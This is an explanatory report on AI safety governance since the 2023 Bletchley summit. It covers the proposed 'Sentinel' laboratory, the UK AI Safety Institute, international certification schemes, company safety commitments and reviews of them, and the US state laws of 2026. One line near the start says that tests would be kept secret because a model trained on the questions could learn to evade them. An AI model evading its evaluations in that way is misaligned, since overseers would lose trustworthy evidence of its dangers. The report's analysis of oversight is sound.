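In June 2023 Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory for AI safety, with the placeholder name "Sentinel". They argued that a government cannot regulate what it neither understands nor can predict, and that private companies employed most of the people who understood advanced AI. Sentinel would have three objectives:

- It would develop ways to test, interpret and control the most capable models, and work out regulation at the same time. Some tests would stay secret, because a model trained on the questions could learn to evade them.
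- It would keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier of knowledge without pushing that frontier forward. It might, for instance, judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown.
- It would support alternatives to large language models, especially designs that people could understand and control more easily.

Blair and Hague also said the laboratory would probably fail unless it met four conditions. It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and they cited Google DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide. It needed the freedoms of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body exempt from many of the usual public-sector rules. Its head had to be a technical expert, perhaps the leader of a top AI laboratory. It also needed strong security to keep dangerous models from leaking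 and to contain dangerous systems.

Britain would launch Sentinel at once and invite allies to join, without charging them a premium. Within five years, the laboratory would provide the international regulatory function for AI, as the regulator's "brain". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* reproduces the argument for combining laboratory and regulator, which is that researchers keep discovering new abilities in existing models, so nobody can write adequate rules once and then just apply them. Companies might at first share their models voluntarily. Later, international law could make membership compulsory for large developers, or participating governments could refuse to buy powerful models that had not gone through Sentinel's evaluations.

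The AI Safety Institute that Britain launched at the summit does similar work under a much narrower mandate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, research safety and share information. The government stated that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release models. It also depended on companies to grant access voluntarily.

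The institute fell short of several of Blair and Hague's conditions. Its predecessor had received an initial £100 million, which would have paid for about five weeks of DeepMind's work. The government promised to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. It also gave the institute priority access to public supercomputers. But the institute is part of the science ministry and lacks ARIA's legal independence. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had co-written an annual review of AI research, not the head of an AI laboratory.

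### Where the institute came from

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government announced funding for the Taskforce in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* on 24 April 2023, seven weeks before Blair and Hague published their report. At the time, ministers mainly wanted to build up British AI and spread its use in public services, though they also wanted the models to be safe. Blair and Hague asked for more money for the existing Taskforce and proposed Sentinel as a separate project.

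The Taskforce's emphasis soon shifted towards safety. On 18 June the government appointed Hogarth to lead it and made safety research before the summit a key focus (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). In September ministers told the UK Parliament that they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. In November its safety research became the AI Safety Institute. The ministry kept the work on public-sector uses and national capability, which had been the Taskforce's main purpose in April, Markson reported (2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

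Blair and Hague may have encouraged this turn towards safety. However, their report came out only five days before Hogarth's appointment, and after Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety. The documents trace the institute to the Taskforce, and none mentions Sentinel.

### The institute and its network in 2026

The Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025 and gave it more work on cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. It still tests leading models before release. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American think tank behind the proposal for an international panel, described the institute as the only non-American body with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year.

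The institute's record counts against Blair and Hague's view that it would be better to fund no laboratory than one too small to matter globally. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a modest budget went further than they expected. But companies decide whether to grant this kind of early access, and the institute has no power to demand it.

Sentinel was to be one laboratory that other countries could join. Instead, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore set up their own institutes, which cooperate with the British one through an international network. Secrecy may help to explain this. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments could run national security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge, and states are reluctant to pool such knowledge in a shared laboratory. Even so, the British institute took on part of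 Sentinel's international role. After the summit, CSIS described it as a planned global repository of knowledge, whose work would be open to "friends and competitors alike", while its American counterpart concentrated on implementing policy.

Blair and Hague's five-year period runs until 2028. So far the institute has advised governments and companies, and there is no international regulator for it to serve.

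### An agency that would certify governments

In September 2023, FLI wanted the summit to start work on such a regulator. Brakel's draft declaration would have set up a working group to design a global agency for advanced AI. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards such as limits on dangerous capabilities, and help countries apply and enforce those standards. Britain would act as its temporary secretariat. Brakel wanted the blueprint ready for the next summit, about six months later. He separately suggested that governments consider a CERN-like institution for safety research.

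Brakel thought no existing organisation was a perfect model, but he referred the government to a detailed design from August. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to local companies.
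3. The organisation checks whether the country's rules and oversight meet the standards and, if so, certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They may also stop selling them advanced chips.

A country that let its developers skip the agreed safety tests would lose its certificate, and its companies would lose customers in every certified country. To strengthen this threat, Trager and colleagues proposed an optional rule that a country must impose the trade bans itself to keep its own certificate. International sanctions normally fail when each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a country that wanted to avoid enforcing the bans would have to persuade many others to refuse as well.

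The design borrows from the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Trager and colleagues preferred these models to the IAEA partly because national regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with leading AI developers would not have to admit foreign inspectors who might learn its secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which as a multinational has an obvious interest in consistent rules across its markets, though the report did not represent their employers' views.

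The import ban looks hard to apply. Once companies use AI throughout their business, almost any product might depend on an uncertified model somewhere in its supply chain. The threat of exclusion would also work better on a small country than on the United States or China, because they supply much of the world's AI and few countries could do without them. The system could begin only after governments had agreed on standards. Trager and colleagues recognised this and asked the summit only for milestones, including agreement within six months on the organisation's structure, but not on the standards themselves. They also suggested that a smaller group of countries might start first.

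The summit took up neither FLI's working group nor the International AI Organisation. The UK government and the other signatories of the Declaration resolved to act "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including later summits. The Chair's Summary records agreement that common safety standards were needed and should be scientifically measurable. This resembles the first step of Trager and colleagues' plan, but the UK government recorded no process for writing the standards and no body to check compliance. Many participants also held that national rules could work together without being identical. That view is compatible with certifying countries, since each would keep its own regulator, but it does not commit them to meeting a shared minimum.

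The idea is still being proposed, though no institution exists to carry it out. The 2025 proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would enforce its rules in much the same way as Trager and colleagues proposed, with a chip ban for uncertified countries. In its September 2026 brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one place could spread across borders. The UN has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. Governments can discuss common rules there, but the Dialogue cannot certify countries or impose sanctions on them.

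## Commitments from AI companies and the step to binding rules

An international agency would have taken years to build, but companies could make promises at once, and seven already had. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the advice on company conduct for the summit started from this list. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would:

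1. test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, partly with outside experts;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
7. prioritise research on risks to society;
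8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues, and the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

Some promises were much easier to check than others. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but they can hardly tell whether it "prioritises" research. The commitments also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

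### Beyond "pinky promises"

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), told TIME that the summit could start a move towards real accountability, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies". CLTR wanted companies to accept far more detailed versions of the White House commitments, after independent experts had examined them. A detailed testing commitment might, for instance, name the tests, the outside testers and a deadline for publishing the results. CLTR gave special weight to sharing information with governments and the public, because this would make every other commitment easier to check.

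Governments would also commit to introducing reporting duties, building the expertise to scrutinise models, and enforcing the rules. CLTR did not expect them to have chosen specific rules by November, so it suggested that they pledge to regulate by a set date, such as the end of 2024. It hoped Britain would lead with a clear plan for its own law. Because it expected governments and companies to settle many of the agreements before the summit, it wanted independent experts involved in the preparations.

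The paper that CLTR published with CETaS in August had put similar steps in order. Janjeva and colleagues gave policymakers three goals:

- **Visibility.** Developers report how they train and test their models, officials keep a central register, and everyone shares records of incidents.
- **Best practice.** Government works with industry and civil society on assessments before a model's release and monitoring afterwards.
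- **Enforcement.** Government uses tools such as licensing and legal liability to hold developers to those practices.

Each goal prepares for the next, because officials who have seen many companies' test results can judge which tests work, recommend them with some authority, and later penalise companies that skip them. Janjeva and colleagues thought licensing might take many years to introduce, so they suggested that developers of the most sophisticated language models first register with the government. They also wanted "red lines" to keep autonomous AI agents out of functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent.

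However, a government could stay at the first stage indefinitely because the framework set no deadline for moving on. CLTR's proposed date would have provided one.

FLI wanted people outside the companies to have more power over model releases. Brakel advised the hosts to look beyond the American commitments and ask companies for their safety plans before the summit, so that other governments could scrutinise them. National law would then require independent auditors to test what potentially dangerous models could do, whether people could control them, and whether they behaved ethically. The law would forbid the release of any model that failed. New national agencies would enforce the standards, and changes to liability law would discourage executives from taking excessive risks.

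### What the companies published

The government asked leading companies for their safety policies in September, the month of FLI's letter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's list also includes a policy from Inflection. These policies were public, whereas FLI had asked only that other governments see the plans.

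The government published its *Emerging processes* paper the same day, with 42 voluntary practices in nine areas. The most ambitious was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company would decide in advance which risks to watch for, whom to notify if it found them, and how dangerous a model must become before the company slowed or paused work.

Fifteen researchers then compared six of the policies with the 42 practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, gave two points for each practice a company clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. The review, which Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published, gave these results:

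| Company | Share of possible points | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Had not yet published a scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Risk management, outside audits and sharing information with governments |
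| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights and prevention of misuse |

Meta's low score partly reflects its open release of model weights, which leaves a developer with little control over what users do. No company met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly after severe misuse. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments, which CLTR had considered very important for checking the other promises. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that this practice was worded too vaguely.

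The scores are a rough guide, because the reviewers worked fast and judged what companies had written, not what they did. They also gave every practice equal weight, so a general promise of safety research counted as much as a plan for withdrawing a dangerous model. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was harsher in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, finding none of the policies "close to adequate", though some were much better than others. He also criticised the government for not asking for independent risk assessments. It had suggested that companies employ outsiders to attack their models, but this would leave the companies in charge of the testing.

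The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), first published on 30 October, compared proposals for governing AI on twelve yes-or-no criteria. The government's *Emerging processes* and Anthropic's scaling policy received identical marks. Both proposed safety measures, but neither included binding rules. FLI chose the criteria, and its own plan met eleven of them, so the totals mainly show how closely each proposal matched FLI's views.

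The plan is more informative than the scores because it adapted Anthropic's four levels of danger and put officials in charge of the decisions. The third level covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training such a model. To release it, the developer would have to estimate the probability of major harm and persuade the authorities that this was below a permitted limit. FLI objected that Anthropic's policy let development continue as long as the company itself considered it safe.

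### The agreement on testing

On 2 November ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed a statement on testing the next generation of models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were the seven from the White House list, Mistral, xAI and Google DeepMind, which was listed separately from Google. China had agreed to the Declaration a day earlier but was not part of this group, and neither were Alibaba and Tencent.

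The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that participants accepted the need for rigorous assessment of new models before and after release, including for risks to national security and public safety. Developers would remain responsible for testing their models. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluated models developed in their countries. They planned to share results, when safe, with other countries where the models would be used. Most leading developers are American, so other governments would depend heavily on the testing the US government arranged and the results it shared.

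Much of the wording was noncommittal. Governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". According to the Chair's Summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models, and the UK government welcomed their commitments to let its new AI Safety Institute test models before release. The statement did not specify how early testers would receive a model, how much of it they could examine or what result would count as a failure. No rule barred a company from releasing a model after a bad result. FLI had wanted outside tests before release and a ban on models that failed them, but the agreement made the tests voluntary and included no ban.

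### Proof of safety, and the case for waiting

The Chair's Summary left the harder ideas to later summits. One was to give voluntary commitments a legal basis. Another was to reverse the burden of proof, so that in some circumstances governments might presume a model dangerous until someone had shown it to be safe. They could apply this to existing models or only to those with certain capabilities.

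If testers find no sign that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but their tests are incomplete, the testing agreement allows the company to release the model. A presumption of danger would require the company to fill the gap in the evidence first. A strict version of that presumption could have stopped new releases altogether because, as Control AI had conceded, nobody knew how to prove an advanced model safe. A limit on estimated risk, as in the third level of FLI's plan, would be less demanding than complete proof. Summit participants discussed a similar idea, a government standard for how often a model may fail or surprise its users.

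Two other subjects on the list overlapped with earlier proposals. Participants suggested that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Janjeva and colleagues had proposed stricter red lines, which would have kept autonomous agents out of such systems. Participants also debated open-source models, which FLI wanted to restrict above certain levels of capability. The hosts recorded arguments on both sides but no conclusion.

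A week earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) had explained why he would not legislate yet. He agreed with the critics that companies should not be relied on to assess the safety of their own models. But he also wanted to encourage innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He preferred to build a public body that could test models. At the close of the summit, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, he said that binding requirements "will likely be necessary", but argued that legislation takes time and should rest on evidence from the tests.

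He and CLTR therefore disagreed more about when to start than about the goal. Brakel had advised governments not to let the apparent complexity of AI delay them, since many useful safeguards do not depend on the details of the technology. Two Oxford academics objected to the speech in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt pointed to the EU's 1995 data protection directive and to laws against discrimination, which set out society's values well before today's AI existed. He feared that regulators who waited would only react to whatever companies had built. Carissa Véliz cited the history of car safety to argue that no industry can regulate itself.

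Sunak's argument is persuasive against a law that fixes particular tests and pass marks, which would soon be out of date, but it is much weaker against reporting duties. CLTR had pointed out that governments could introduce these while they worked out the rest, and the reports would supply some of the evidence Sunak wanted. Without such duties, the government depended on companies' goodwill for the information it needed to decide whether to regulate them.

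### From Seoul to 2026

The next round of promises was more specific. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Companies without a safety framework had to publish one before the French summit. Each would assess its models' risks, set the level of risk it considered intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that level and what it would do if a model exceeded it. This partly met CLTR's request for checkable promises, because anyone could see whether a company had published its framework by the deadline, but each company still chose its own risk limit.

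The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reviewed progress since Bletchley in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which it sent to the French hosts in November 2024 and updated the following February. It described the testing plan as part of Bletchley's legacy and counted the Seoul commitments and the EU's AI Act among the "meaningful steps forward". It gave itself and other campaigners much of the credit for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. It still repeated its request that companies submit their safety plans before the summit, and it asked governments outside the EU to put the voluntary commitments into law too. According to Hardin's *AI Safety Index Released* (2024), FLI's first safety index had found "significant gaps" at six leading developers in December 2024.

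GovAI's researchers put more weight on companies keeping their existing commitments than on securing new ones. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, called for companies to report on their frameworks at each summit, where public scrutiny would press them to deliver. It warned that asking for too much could drive participants away, especially with a new American administration taking office. But in Paris, discussions of company safety plans took place on the margins of the summit. Some reporting continued through the OECD, to which many Seoul signatories had submitted first reports by November 2025, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

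By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models reached specified levels of danger, according to reviewers for FLI's latest index cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The British government had made such commitments central to responsible capability scaling in 2023. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Mistral and xAI, both parties to the testing statement at Bletchley, received failing grades, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek.

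FLI has long campaigned for strict rules, and its reviewers relied largely on public documents. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards. These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies. A weaker promise gives outsiders less to hold a company to, though it does not prove that the company will behave worse.

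### Promises that became law

Labour, then in opposition, reacted to the Bletchley agreement by promising binding rules for developers of powerful AI. After the party won the 2024 election, its government began drafting a bill. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), media reports suggested that the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

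That paper, written with people from industry, academia and civil society, supported binding duties on well-resourced developers but advised against copying the existing promises into an act of Parliament, because some would not translate easily into law and technical details would become outdated quickly. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, each company defines intolerable risk for itself, so making those definitions binding would subject the most cautious company to the strictest rule. The Tony Blair Institute recommended that Parliament set broad principles and leave thresholds and tests to expert bodies. It also argued that the AI Safety Institute should not become a regulator, because companies might then trust it less. A year earlier, Blair and Hague had wanted their proposed laboratory to eventually become part of a regulator.

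The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025, a year after the date CLTR had suggested. In July 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) placed Britain between a more cautious EU and a United States less willing to address the risks. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, within CLTR's timetable, though lawmakers had begun work on it well before the summit. Matthias Holweg, another of the Oxford academics who responded to Sunak's speech, had predicted that British rules would matter little because companies would follow a single global standard and look to the EU for it.

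The US Congress left room for states to make their own rules. The duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), except the Illinois audits, which come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
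| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

In 2023 the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers, whereas the New York law will give the developers it covers three days to report a critical incident. Publishing a framework, which was voluntary at Bletchley and Seoul, likewise becomes a duty. But that duty does not determine how strict the framework must be, so a company that relaxes its rule on pausing may still comply. The Illinois audits come closest to FLI's demand for independent scrutiny, but the law requires them once a year, while FLI wanted auditors to examine each potentially dangerous model before its release.
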